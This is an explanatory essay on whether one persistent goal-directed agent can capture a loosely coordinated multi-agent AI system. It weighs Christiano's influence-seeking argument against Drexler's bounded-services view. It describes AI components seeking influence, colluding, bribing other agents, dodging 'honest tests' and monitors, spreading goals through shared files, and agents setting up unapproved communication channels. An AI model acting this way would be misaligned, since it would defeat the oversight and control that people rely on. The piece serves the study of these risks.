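# Capture of a Loosely Coordinated AI System by One Goal-Directed Component

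## What capture means and which systems it could happen to

Many AI products now run on several components instead of one model. One language-model agent (a language model that calls tools and reads their output in a loop) may write software, a second may check it, and a third may decide whether to release it. A composite is a system of this kind in which no single component has the job of deciding the joint output. A composite is captured when one component has lasting control over it, so that the system's results follow that component's goal and would change if the goal changed.

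Most composite AI systems are not very coherent. Their parts may make inconsistent decisions, pursue conflicting goals, or keep no goal from one task to the next. Researchers disagree about whether incoherence makes capture easier or harder, partly because they use the word "incoherent" for several different conditions.

### A hundred agents and one product

Suppose a company hands the upkeep of its accounting program to 100 agents. Sixty propose changes, and twenty-five review the proposals for faults. Five schedulers choose which reviewed changes come to a vote, and in what order. The last ten vote, and a change goes in if six approve. No agent oversees the whole process, so the program at the end of a month is the result of several thousand small decisions.

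The example is invented, but systems of this size exist. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, set hundreds of agents to work building a web browser from scratch. They worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, reports a peak of about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour. Cursor's final design is a doubtful case of a composite because a "root planner" owns all of the user's instructions and hands out tasks. Deciding where the project goes is the root planner's job, so doing that would not be capture. Cursor's first attempt, in which agents of equal status picked their own tasks from a shared file, fits the definition better. A composite can also arise without anyone designing it. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents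 in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) helped one another through a message board that nobody had approved.

### Parts that finish and parts that carry on

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is a translation system, which takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It may need deep knowledge of history or chemistry to do this well, but its goal is only to translate the text it was given. The bound on results means that the task has a point at which it is complete, the bound on resources means that off-task work uses up resources the task needs, and the bound on time means that nothing after the deadline counts towards success.

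A bounded component is a part that does a set task with limited resources and time and keeps no goal from one task to the next. Cursor's workers come close to this. Each takes one task, works on its own copy of the code without communicating with the other workers, and submits a single report at the end. The sixty proposers in the accounting example work the same way.

A persistent component pursues the same goal across many tasks or rounds and adapts its actions to it. The goal has to be stored in the model's weights, in a standing instruction, or in a file of notes that survives from one session to the next. Suppose one of the five schedulers has a notes file that includes the aim of moving the accounting program onto a database called Larch. When the approvers reject a Larch change, this scheduler proposes a smaller one the following week. It differs from the other 99 agents in how long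 its goal lasts, and it need not be more intelligent than they are. In practice, persistence is a matter of degree, since a worker that leaves notes for its successor already has some of it.

### Swapping the goal

An experiment can test whether the scheduler has captured the system. It compares two versions of the system, one with "Larch" in the notes file and one with the name of a rival database, Alder. The other 99 agents have the same models, instructions and tools in both versions, but they can react to whatever the scheduler does. Both versions run for many rounds. If the first version's program ends up using Larch and the second's ends up using Alder, and neither changes after the other agents have had time to object, the scheduler is in control.

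Let *S*(*g*, *h*) be how well the results serve goal *h* when the component pursues goal *g*. Capture requires *S*(Larch, Larch) to be well above *S*(Alder, Larch), and *S*(Alder, Alder) to be well above *S*(Larch, Alder). The second comparison guards against the common mistake of thinking the scheduler is powerful when its goal only matches what the group already prefers. If the program ends up on Larch in both runs, the group preferred Larch anyway.

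A component may control some of a system's decisions but not others. A scheduler that can choose between two reasonable databases may be unable to get the approvers to delete the customer records, so one successful swap establishes capture over only some decisions. The experiment can also be hard to run. A goal written in a notes file is easy to edit, but nobody can yet be sure of changing a goal in a model's weights without changing anything else.

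### Near misses

Cursor's flat design shows that one component can greatly affect a system without steering it. Agents had to lock the shared file before changing it, and they held locks too long or forgot to release them. Lin writes that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. An agent holding a lock would stall the project in the same way whatever its goal. This is disruption, which stops a composite from working without directing it toward any goal. Blocking becomes steering when it is selective. A reviewer that rejects every change except those that favour Larch can steer the project without proposing anything.

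Collusion is different. Suppose seven of the ten approvers have agreed to back Larch. A change needs six votes to pass, so swapping the goal of any one of the seven doesn't affect the outcome, but swapping the goals of several at once can. The seven control the group together, so no single one has captured it.

Persuasion is harder to classify. If the scheduler has persuaded the approvers to prefer Larch themselves, a later swap to Alder may have no effect, even though the scheduler started the process. An early swap shows which part set the direction, but that part has lasting control only if a late swap also works. Something like this handover occurs between language-model agents. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund. It found that recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it, but often gave it up when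 their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed. The weaker agent's behaviour spread even though that agent controlled nothing.

"Goal drift" originally meant a single agent straying from its instructions. Arike and colleagues, in *Technical Report* (2025), found it in every agent they put under adversarial pressure, though firmly reminding the agent that it had only one goal reduced the drift considerably. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the term to groups, where drift occurs when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. In their example, a verifier keeps rejecting answers that already satisfy the task, and the searchers keep searching until the task fails. In accounting, a reviewer might similarly keep demanding one more test of a new tax rate until the filing deadline has passed.

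An over-strict verifier does have power, since answers would probably get shorter if it preferred short ones instead. But it has no goal that outlasts the task, and it does not change tactics between tasks to protect its standard. Drift could still create a captor if the exaggerated subgoal is saved to a file that the next task reads.

As a remedy, Shen and colleagues trained a supervising agent to watch the other agents and step in when they strayed. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, it raised the score of single agents by 6.66 points, with an average of 0.93 interventions per task, and that of a five-role system by 5.34 points. This suggests that a supervisor with a different goal might also need few interventions to change a system's outcomes.

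### Goals that no part holds

A composite can also pursue a goal that none of its components has. The textbook example is actor-critic learning, a method of training by reward in which the actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic tries to predict the true reward accurately. Neither part aims at the reward, but the pair behaves as if it did. The same could happen in the accounting program if reviewers only tried to predict what users would click on, and proposers wrote whatever got a high prediction. The program would fill up with things to click, although no agent was trying to get clicks.

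The swap needs some care in such cases, because capture requires results that serve the component's goal, not just results that depend on the component. If the critic is made to predict a different quantity, the pair will pursue that quantity, so the results depend on the critic. But they do not serve the critic's goal, which is accuracy, because predicting either quantity satisfies that goal equally well.

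*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a formal account of when a group like this counts as one agent. It compares a detailed causal model of the system, which contains every member, with a coarse model that replaces the group with a single decision-maker with one utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). The group counts as one agent if the coarse model correctly predicts what the group does and how it responds when somebody changes the members' incentives or surroundings. The actor-critic pair meets this condition, with the reward as its utility.

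They also tested the idea on voting, in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute, the experimenters change citizens' taste for pollution, and a model that treats each country as one agent has to predict the new levels. When countries took the median vote, the model's error was 88.6% lower than that of a baseline that always predicted the original levels. When each country instead followed the wishes of one randomly drawn citizen, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. The simulation is a proof of concept, and the model may have failed partly because the random rule is hard to learn. Still, the random rule shows that an individual can get their way in every round without anyone having lasting control. A country under one permanent dictator would also look just as much like a single agent as a country with fair median votes,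 so acting like a single agent is not enough to show that a system has been captured.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction. If every part of the group follows a fixed policy, one that stays the same however the rest of the system changes, then the group can be an agent only in a trivial sense, given some technical conditions on how the two models correspond. A fixed policy may still react to each incoming message, as long as the rule for reacting never changes. The theorem does not apply if even one part lacks a fixed policy, for example if one scheduler revises its strategy while 99 other agents do not.

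Researchers can also look for a collective without a causal model. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends measuring how much information the members carry jointly that none of them carries alone. It discusses an experiment by Riedl in which ten agents each name a number, the numbers must add up to a hidden target, and the only feedback is "too high" or "too low". Groups did better only when their members were both aligned and different enough to complement one another. Such a measure can detect a collective, but it does not identify whose goal the collective serves.

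### Three ways to be incoherent

Noise is incoherence in which parts decide inconsistently and their errors point in no common direction. Show one approver the same change ten times and it says yes seven times and no three times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this in single models by splitting error into two pieces:

error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, the erratic part, rather than bias, the consistent part. Suppose an approver should reject a faulty change, and a rejection scores 1 and an approval 0. An approver that rejects it 70% of the time has an expected squared error of 0.30, with 0.09 from bias and 0.21 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.7. An approver that approves it every time is always wrong but perfectly coherent, with an error-incoherence of 0, because all of its error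 comes from bias.

The tested models, among them Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025. Variance accounted for a larger share of their errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Size had a mixed effect. In one model family, the larger versions were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. These results are for models working alone and don't show how the noise of 100 agents would combine.

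Division is incoherence in which parts of a system hold stable aims that conflict. Twelve of the reviewers reject anything that slows the accounting program down, and the other thirteen reject anything that weakens its security. Each reviewer gives the same answer if asked twice. Designers often want division because, as Drexler points out, a client benefits when one agent proposes and a rival criticizes.

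In cycling, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the ten approvers must decide whether to release a payroll feature now, redesign it first, or drop it. Their rankings are as follows:

| Approvers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | release | redesign | drop |
| 3 | redesign | drop | release |
| 3 | drop | release | redesign |

Release beats redesign by seven votes to three, redesign beats drop by seven to three, and drop beats release by six to four. The group therefore has no consistent ranking, even though every approver does. Polling each approver ten times and taking its most common answer would remove most of the noise from the system, but not the cycle or the disagreement among the reviewers.

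There are two opposing views of what happens when one scheduler in such a system keeps working for Larch. One, associated with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that the scheduler takes control by default, because it is the only part still pursuing the same goal after the others have finished their tasks. The other, which draws on Drexler, is that the scheduler achieves little, because parts with short tasks and competing aims offer it little to take over and have many chances to stop it.

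## The case that a persistent goal wins by default

The view that the scheduler takes control by default goes back to a blog post. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described two ways in which people could lose control of a world full of AI systems. One is gradual: the systems get better at raising whatever is easy to measure, such as profit or reported safety, and human intentions count for less and less. The other can end in a sudden breakdown, and it comes from what he calls influence-seeking patterns. A pattern here can be almost anything that keeps acting in a recognizable way, and his examples include corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. The argument has five premises:

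1. Some patterns act to expand their own influence.
2. Training can select such patterns, because performing well is a good way to gain influence.
3. Once present, they tend to grow and can come to dominate a large system, unless competition or a successful effort at suppression stops them.
4. Suppression works only while the suppressor knows or understands something that the influence-seekers do not.
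5. A messy, distributed world gives them more and more openings.

Christiano writes about whole economies, but he holds that the concern is the same whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across many interacting agents, so it should also apply to the accounting program and its 100 agents. The scheduler's goal is Larch, not influence itself, but influence is useful for a great many goals, and a scheduler that keeps losing votes on Larch has a reason to seek a say in who votes.

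He seems to use "messy" to mean that many agents interact without a common plan, which is closest to division. The argument does not involve noise or cycling.

### How an influence-seeker gets in

Suppose a company trains many versions of an agent and keeps the ones that do well. A version that cares about the task does well, but so does one that cares about influence and understands that the company deploys only good performers, and the company can't tell the two apart by their scores.

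Christiano gives a reason to expect training to produce many influence-seeking agents and a reason to expect few. Influence is useful for many different goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target, so a search through possible agents may find influence-seekers more often than agents with the intended goal. But training makes small changes to agents that already work, so an agent might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to be useful. Christiano's answer to how often training would produce influence-seekers is "I don't know". He thought it very plausible that they would appear by default, and possible but less likely that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

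In the discussion under Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued, and Christiano agreed, that the post's point is about selection. Systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so they spread unless somebody removes them. Shulman was objecting to the news site Vox, which took the post as a warning about machines that are good at persuading people.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) states this idea more precisely. It uses the term "cognitive pattern" for something within an AI that favours certain actions. The more those actions cause the pattern to have influence once the AI is deployed, the more strongly training selects the pattern.

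But a component can survive training without keeping one goal across many tasks. *Fitness-Seekers*, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research published in January 2026, defines an influence-seeker as a cognitive pattern whose final goal is influence over the AI's behaviour. Such a pattern generally seeks influence only over the period in which selection happens. The result is a persistent component if that period is a whole deployment, but it may be no more persistent than one of the sixty proposers if the period is a single training step.

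Developers may also build persistent components on purpose. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, examined the first half of Christiano's post, on measurable goals, and thought the prospects better if AI consists of bounded services. A police system that must minimize complaints by the end of the day will not advertise to convince the public that complaining is useless, although it might give better protection to people who do not complain. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that long-term planning on open-ended problems brings economic, political or military gain, so there are strong incentives to build systems that do it. That seems right for the accounting program too, because a scheduler works better if it remembers last month's decisions.

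### Adversaries inside one agent

Christiano starts from many systems, whereas Demski and Garrabrant (2019) start from a single agent in *Embedded Agency*. They point out that an agent made of parts can have adversaries inside it as well as outside. In the chapter *Subsystem Alignment*, they imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first into believing that things are going well.

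There are ordinary reasons for building such an agent, even though nobody would want one. A house-building agent may need a part that works on stairs. If that part optimizes only for stairs, the house will be worse. If it has the whole goal of building a house, dividing the work has achieved little. If its job is to satisfy the rest of the agent, it has an incentive to look successful even when it isn't. And where designers don't know how to divide a problem, they have to search by trial and error, which may produce something that is itself an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this mesa-optimization. The learned system can have a different objective from the process that produced it, as long as pursuing that objective led to good scores in training.

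Demski and Garrabrant add to Christiano's argument that a design should not depend on its parts being similarly powerful. The checks in the accounting program might work while all 100 agents run on the same model, then fail when somebody upgrades the schedulers. They recommend aiming for a unified system whose parts do not work against each other. On this view, division is a weakness even when each part is there for a good reason.

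Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Subsystem Alignment* that the argument seems to assume parts with long-term goals. A part can instead have a subgoal with a time limit, or a restricted set of actions. Shah tries to write good blog posts, for example, but he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence as far as possible. Garrabrant himself called the story of a designed subsystem taking over "pretty unrealistic". He thought a failed design was much more likely to go off in a random direction, which would usually disrupt the system rather than capture it.

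### Growth without intelligence

An influence-seeker does not have to be clever, or even an agent. Wentworth (2020), in *Demons in Imperfect Search*, imagines a ball rolling down a hilly landscape. The ball represents an optimization process that responds only to the local slope, so it can miss a steep drop behind a small bump. Some bumps happen to steer the ball along their own side. When two bumps push it in different directions, the ball follows one and leaves the other behind. Over time it ends up beside bumps that are better and better at steering it, until high walls, which Wentworth calls demons, hold it in and it hardly descends at all.

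One of his real examples is a gene that biases inheritance in its own favour. Some male mice carry a variant on the Y chromosome that makes all their offspring male. The variant reaches all of a male's offspring instead of the usual half, so it leaves twice as many copies in the next generation as an ordinary Y chromosome. It keeps that advantage even as females become rare, and could spread until the population dies out. Another example, closer to the accounting program, is managers who choose actions that make them look good. Some of those actions change how the company evaluates managers, which makes it even easier to look good without raising profits.

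Wentworth describes a mechanism for growth that requires only a blind spot and a feedback loop, but he admits that he does not know what properties an environment must have for demons to appear. Daniel Kokotajlo asked how a demon differs from an ordinary dead end in a search. He cited EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for inventing rules of thumb, in which one rule inserted its own name as the creator of other useful rules and so got used more often. Kokotajlo guessed that if the program had run forever, it would have stayed stuck with that trick. Richard Ngo added that a self-reinforcing loop is not yet an optimizer.

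The mouse gene spreads very effectively, but it has no further goal for the population to serve, and driving its host to extinction is disruption rather than capture. Wentworth's examples support the premise that some patterns grow, but they give much less support to the idea that the system then works towards anything in particular.

### Whether influence survives the task

Influence that disappears at the end of each task cannot accumulate. Suppose a component's influence grows by a fraction *r* during a task, and a fraction *c* of the total survives to the next one. After *n* tasks its influence has changed by a factor of

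(*c*(1 + *r*))ⁿ

which grows only if *c*(1 + *r*) is greater than 1. Say the scheduler gains 20% per task. If it keeps 90% of its influence between tasks, then after 50 tasks it has about 47 times what it started with. If it keeps 80%, it has about 13% of what it started with. This is a crude model, because influence does not come in a single unit and no component can control more than all of the decisions. Still, Christiano's third premise needs *c* to be high enough, and a moderate amount of forgetting can reverse the result.

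Deleting the scheduler's notes file lowers *c*, but the scheduler's influence can also survive in the code that earlier agents left behind. A worker with no memory still reads that code, and if half of it already assumes Larch, the worker will probably write for Larch too.

In the colonization of New Zealand, which Clarke uses as a comparison, British influence outlasted the land deals that produced it. Māori tribes sold land to the British for goods such as guns and metal tools. They had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the British kept the land, which made room for more settlers. In 1848 they bought over 30% of New Zealand for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. The British also had an outside power behind them, so the case is better evidence about how influence accumulates than about how one component among equals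 starts to gain it.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 follow-up, comes closest to restating Christiano's argument for composites. Most instances of a model may want only to score well on their current task. One of them might still pick up an ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because somebody gave it a very ambitious task. It could then pass the goal on through memory files, chat channels or a shared codebase, so the goal might need to arise only once. Short-term goals are less likely to spread this way because an agent that cares only about its current reward has little reason to make later agents care about the same thing.

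The post's example of a spreading trait is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a period often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. This is evidence that odd behaviour can spread between instances, but it could have happened without any instance pursuing a plan. The post's prediction about goals is also cautious, saying that long-term goals are "somewhat likely" to win. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents improvised a message board, the kind of channel through which traits could spread.

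### Rivals and bribes

Christiano allows that competition can stop an influence-seeker. Suppose the accounting program has a second persistent scheduler, whose notes favour Alder. The two can block each other over the choice of database, but both would benefit if schedulers gained power over approvers, so neither has a reason to block that. A balance between them lasts only if they hold each other back or happen to grow at the same rate. If one gains 20% a week and the other 15%, and neither hinders the other, equal influence at the start becomes roughly nine to one after a year.

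In the discussion of Christiano's post, Ngo argued that the influence-seekers with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might have good reason to police one another. Wei Dai, another participant, answered with the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without especially strong coordination. Ngo replied that coordination was still the key issue. He thought it would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies but fairly easy for systems about as powerful as countries.

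Bounded components can also obstruct a captor. As Redwood Research observes, an agent that cares only about its own reward would report another instance if doing so earned it a reward. The same motive makes such agents easy to bribe. An ambitious instance could promise them reward in return for help, and the promise would be credible as long as a takeover looked possible, because keeping it afterwards would take almost no resources. The risk of capture therefore depends both on how many agents have no stake in Larch and on whether the scheduler or the people running the system can offer them more.

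### Suppression and what it needs to know

Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seekers "immune systems". He argues that they depend on an "epistemic advantage", and that influence-seekers that can outthink an immune system will avoid detection and may take it over. An automated immune system could itself become an influence-seeker, because it comes out of the same kind of training.

Tests of behaviour are especially vulnerable to influence-seeking systems, because if developers give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get power. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own reward inside an isolated container. An AI that wants reward now may accept and reveal that motive. An influence-seeker will refuse, because developers might not deploy it if it accepts. If developers keep retraining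 until no model takes the offer, they may end up with models that are harder to catch.

Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* gives a mathematical version of the difficulty. Suppose a safe program prints 1 forever, a single 0 is a catastrophe, and an inspector who cannot understand the code can only watch the output. Some programs of length *L* print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain that a program of that length is safe, the inspector has to wait longer than the slowest of these takes to print its 0. Demski and Garrabrant call this time *BB*(*L*) because it is a form of the Busy Beaver function. *BB*(*L*) grows faster than any computable function, even after it is divided by an exponential, so averaging over all programs of length *L* does not help much.

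The result concerns certainty in the extreme case where the inspector knows nothing about the code. Real developers can restrict a program as well as watch it. The blogger nostalgebraist made this point in the comments on *Subsystem Alignment*, using the example of a model that only chooses which items to show a user. Even a superhuman AI in its place could not do much harm through that output. In the accounting program, requiring six votes for a change restrains the scheduler even if no approver understands what it is doing.

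Christiano's fourth premise is therefore convincing for suppression that relies on detection, but weaker for suppression that relies on fixed limits. The body's immune system does not have to outthink a tumour to suppress it. A clever scheduler might still get around a fixed limit by persuading approvers or changing the voting rule, depending on what else it has access to. A messy system makes this easier because, with thousands of small decisions and no agent watching the whole, there are more places where a limit is missing or badly set.

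However, Christiano added that avoiding end-to-end optimization, in which one training process shapes the whole system for a final score, may help prevent influence-seekers from emerging, because people can better understand and control the separate pieces. So a composite may be less likely to produce an influence-seeker but more vulnerable once it has one.

### One captor or many

Christiano writes about influence-seeking systems in the plural, and Clarke's later summary of the story also begins with "many agentic AI systems". In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a world in which AIs "of all sorts of shapes and sizes" do the work. The catastrophe in the 2019 post is a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at around the same time. People would have lost control, but this is not capture by the definition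 used here, because swapping the goal of any one system might change very little.

The argument needs a further premise to conclude that one of many influence-seeking components will capture the system. Wentworth's landscape suggests a possible premise. The ball can take only one path, so if two bumps lead in different directions, it can follow at most one. A composite has the same limit when it must settle on a single joint result, such as which database the accounting program uses. But when it makes many separate decisions, several persistent components could each control some of them indefinitely.

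Christiano also did not present any of this as the most likely future. He wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, and he said in the discussion that in his median outcome, people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### What this view predicts

Christiano's argument implies that if the accounting program ran for a year instead of a month, with the same agents and checks, the scheduler's goal should show up in more and more of the results, because each success makes the next one easier. On the view that draws on Drexler, the scheduler should be about as weak in the twelfth month as in the first, if tasks really end and little passes from one to the next.

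The two views also differ on the effect of a larger system. If another 900 agents with separate jobs and no common plan were added, Christiano's argument implies that the scheduler would have more openings, while on the opposing view it would have more reviewers and rivals to get past.

Redwood Research has proposed a kind of experiment that could help settle this. An adversary would control a small, perhaps random, fraction of an AI's actions and try to cause a failure elsewhere in the system, for instance by spreading its goal to other instances. Researchers could then test whether the adversary succeeds more or less often as the system runs longer or contains more agents.

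## The case that bounded and divided systems resist capture

Drexler's position implies that the scheduler will fail to capture Larch. The argument is that most parts of a composite have bounded tasks and therefore no use for lasting influence. A part that seeks such influence needs help from others, which have reasons to refuse because Drexler wants the system divided into parts with conflicting aims. The argument does not rely on cycling or noise, though noise matters to the separate question of how often a persistent component would arise.

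### Goals that end with the task

Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in conversation that a narrow goal can require an enormous subgoal. For example, a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess might turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized this as instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same few subgoals, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Christiano's premise that influence is useful for a great many goals is similar.

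Drexler points out that Bostrom's thesis applies only to agents whose final goals concern the future. Drexler's example of a translation system has no such goals, however intelligent it becomes, and training for efficiency should remove any plans that reach beyond the task, and even the modelling that would support them. Shah's reply to Demski and Garrabrant, that a part can have a subgoal with a time limit, relies on the same idea. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler traces the contrary intuition to biology, since every intelligence people knew before AI came from evolution.

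Drexler accepts that a system of bounded services may still drift as a whole towards Bostrom's subgoals. Useful software survives, competition improves the technology, and services that earn money get more resources. He calls these tendencies "tropisms" and compares the system to an economy, which grows without having a will. Such a system has no captor by the swap test, because replacing any one component's goal would not change the system's direction. Bounding the parts therefore doesn't prevent the whole from growing and protecting itself, though it may prevent any one part from planning this.

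### Separate roles

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes how to organize AI systems for jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. Some models propose plans and others criticize them. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors check the results. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), humans choose between plans with advice from competing AI systems. Drexler would allow even an extremely capable model to fill any of these roles, because the limits apply to the role.

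A proposer that favoured Larch would have to write down its plan because other systems must carry it out, and critics would read that plan. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. A single agent that plans and acts could hide its reasons. The accounting program already separates proposing, reviewing and approving, but no agent checks what its schedulers do, which is a design fault by Drexler's standards.

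*Role Architectures* (2023) adds that narrow roles make alignment easier. A reviewer, for example, has to behave well only on the inputs and actions its role allows, while a public chatbot has to handle anything people type into it.

Advice is a harder case, because an adviser can steer a decision without any power to make it. Drexler's remedy is to change what the adviser's training rewards. Let *P*(*a*) be the chance that the client follows advice *a*, and *V*(*a*) the benefit if the client does. An adviser trained to produce results maximizes

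*P*(*a*) × *V*(*a*)

if ignored advice produces nothing. Suppose a migration would save 100 hours of work, and that approvers accept an honest description of it 40% of the time and an exaggerated one 80% of the time. Exaggeration raises the expected saving from 40 hours to 80. An adviser trained to maximize *V*(*a*) alone scores 100 either way and gains nothing by exaggerating.

This removes an incentive that training would otherwise create. It does little about an adviser that already pursues Larch for some other reason. Drexler himself expects competition to favour systems that manipulate their users unless something counteracts it.

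### Why collusion is fragile

Checks between parts are worthless if the parts conspire. Drexler thinks designers can easily prevent this, and in 2019 he listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The 2025 essay added communication to the list. The accounting program does rather badly on it:

| Condition | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | In the accounting program |
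|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | few | many | six approvers are enough |
| Effect of a defector | partial collusion works | one defector ruins it | four approvers can refuse without effect |
| Similarity | shared histories and goals | different histories, opposed goals | reviewers disagree, but all may run on one model |
| Communication | free between any pair | a few limited channels | everyone reads the same code |
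| Decisions | repeated and visible | single and mostly hidden | thousands in a month |
| Knowledge of these conditions | shared by all | patchy | depends on the instructions |

Drexler argues that engineers have ordinary reasons to choose conditions that make collusion harder. They want several models to propose answers so they can choose the best, and several to critique them because one may catch what another misses. They run fixed models without memory to get stable results, and they give each model only the information its task requires.

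The benefit of having many critics depends heavily on how different they are. If ten critics each join a conspiracy with probability 0.8, independently, all ten join about 11% of the time. If they all run on the same model and always decide alike, all ten join 80% of the time. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models get larger and more capable, so additional critics may be less independent than they seem.

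Drexler also considers a worst case, in which superintelligent systems in near-total isolation infer one another's existence and coordinate without exchanging a message. He replies that such systems would also infer that systems unlike themselves exist, including hostile judges, and would see that deception is risky. This argument is persuasive if the judges really are different, but it offers little reassurance about 100 copies of one model. Christiano partly agrees with Drexler's general point. In a 2015 essay that Drexler quotes, Christiano said that the argument for robust collusion made "a lot of implicit assumptions".

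Letting any reviewer block a change is the surest way to let one defector ruin a conspiracy, but it also makes it easier for a reviewer that favours Larch to block changes selectively. Drexler doesn't discuss this trade-off. Critics who only advise avoid the problem, although the people or systems they advise may ignore them.

### The step that needs another premise

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

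1. Each part has a task with limits on results, resources and time.
2. A part whose goal ends with its task gains nothing from lasting influence, so it does not seek any.
3. If a part seeks influence anyway, separate roles stop it from proposing, approving and carrying out a change alone.
4. It would therefore need other parts to collude with it, and collusion is fragile.
5. So no part can steer the whole.

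Step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps. Collusion is fragile only if designers can control what information reaches each part, which Drexler explicitly assumes. That assumption is reasonable for a question-answering system in a sealed environment, but it is much stronger for agents that share a codebase. The 1,200 agents of July 2026 found a communication channel even though they worked in separate sandboxes.

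Step 4 also implicitly assumes that the scheduler can steer the system only with the help of approvers who share its goal. It may only need them to vote honestly on the changes it puts in front of them, so one part of a system can exploit the honest work of all the others without any collusion. Ruling out collusion therefore seems to me too narrow a defense of a composite system, but Drexler's broader position includes an answer to this problem.

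Drexler holds that the work of running a system also consists of bounded tasks, since consulting users, selecting components, allocating resources, monitoring quality and installing upgrades each have an end. If designers can divide the scheduler's job in the same way and check each piece, no single scheduler will control enough of the work to steer the system. The argument then depends on whether designers can also divide the work of combining the parts.

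### Does a planner count as bounded?

Richard Ngo doubted that a system of AI services could be both safe and competitive with a unified agent. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, he argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete.

Ngo gave writing his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He thought that modules with roles people can understand would lose to ones that training shapes freely, though he didn't object to modules as such. If the roles didn't have to be understandable, he added, one could call each lobe of the human brain a "service".

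Ngo's objection to the inference from parts to whole concerns an overseer, a service that combines the others to perform new tasks. To carry out complex plans, it would need broad knowledge of the world and probably training episodes of arbitrary length. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case the two would disagree about whether one built that way could compete.

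In the discussion under *The Open Agency Model*, a supporter of the idea estimated that cross-checking every answer with other models would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. A critic there worried that even if every part is mostly aligned, each is under pressure to obtain a larger share of the budget.

A component that writes long-term plans is the hardest to classify. It can take a request, return a ten-year plan and stop, so it is bounded in Drexler's sense no matter how many years the plan covers. Suppose such a planner slips Larch into a one-year plan for the accounting program. The planner has influenced the whole year, but it has no lasting control, because it finished in January and changing its goal in June would have no effect.

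The answer changes if the company asks for a new plan every month. If each copy of the planner sees the current state of the program and has the same leaning towards Larch in its weights, twelve answers can amount to one continuous effort, even if no copy remembers the last. Running models without memory, as Drexler recommends, removes the notes file but not the leaning in the weights. Adding memory makes each task less bounded, since an assistant that learns a customer's wishes has some reason to look beyond the present request.

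In 2019 developers got short horizons with almost no effort, because training produced little else. That is no longer true, since Cursor's agents worked on their browser for close to a week. The design that Cursor settled on supports both Drexler and Ngo, because its workers resemble Drexler's services and its root planner resembles Ngo's overseer. This is only one company and one kind of job, but it suggests that persistence will tend to be concentrated in the coordinating role.

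Ngo and Drexler agreed more about the dangers than about the forecast. Ngo thought a system of services was significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. Drexler agreed with him that a system with no humans left in it and a goal such as maximizing shareholder value would be dangerous. Drexler also wrote in his report that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study.

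### How often would a persistent component arise?

Even a composite with poor defences is safe from capture if none of its parts keeps a goal for long. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears about misaligned AI rest on the assumption that a superintelligence will be "supercoherent", whereas humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, behave inconsistently. His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Some listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and AI models. A second group ranked the entities by intelligence, and a third ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

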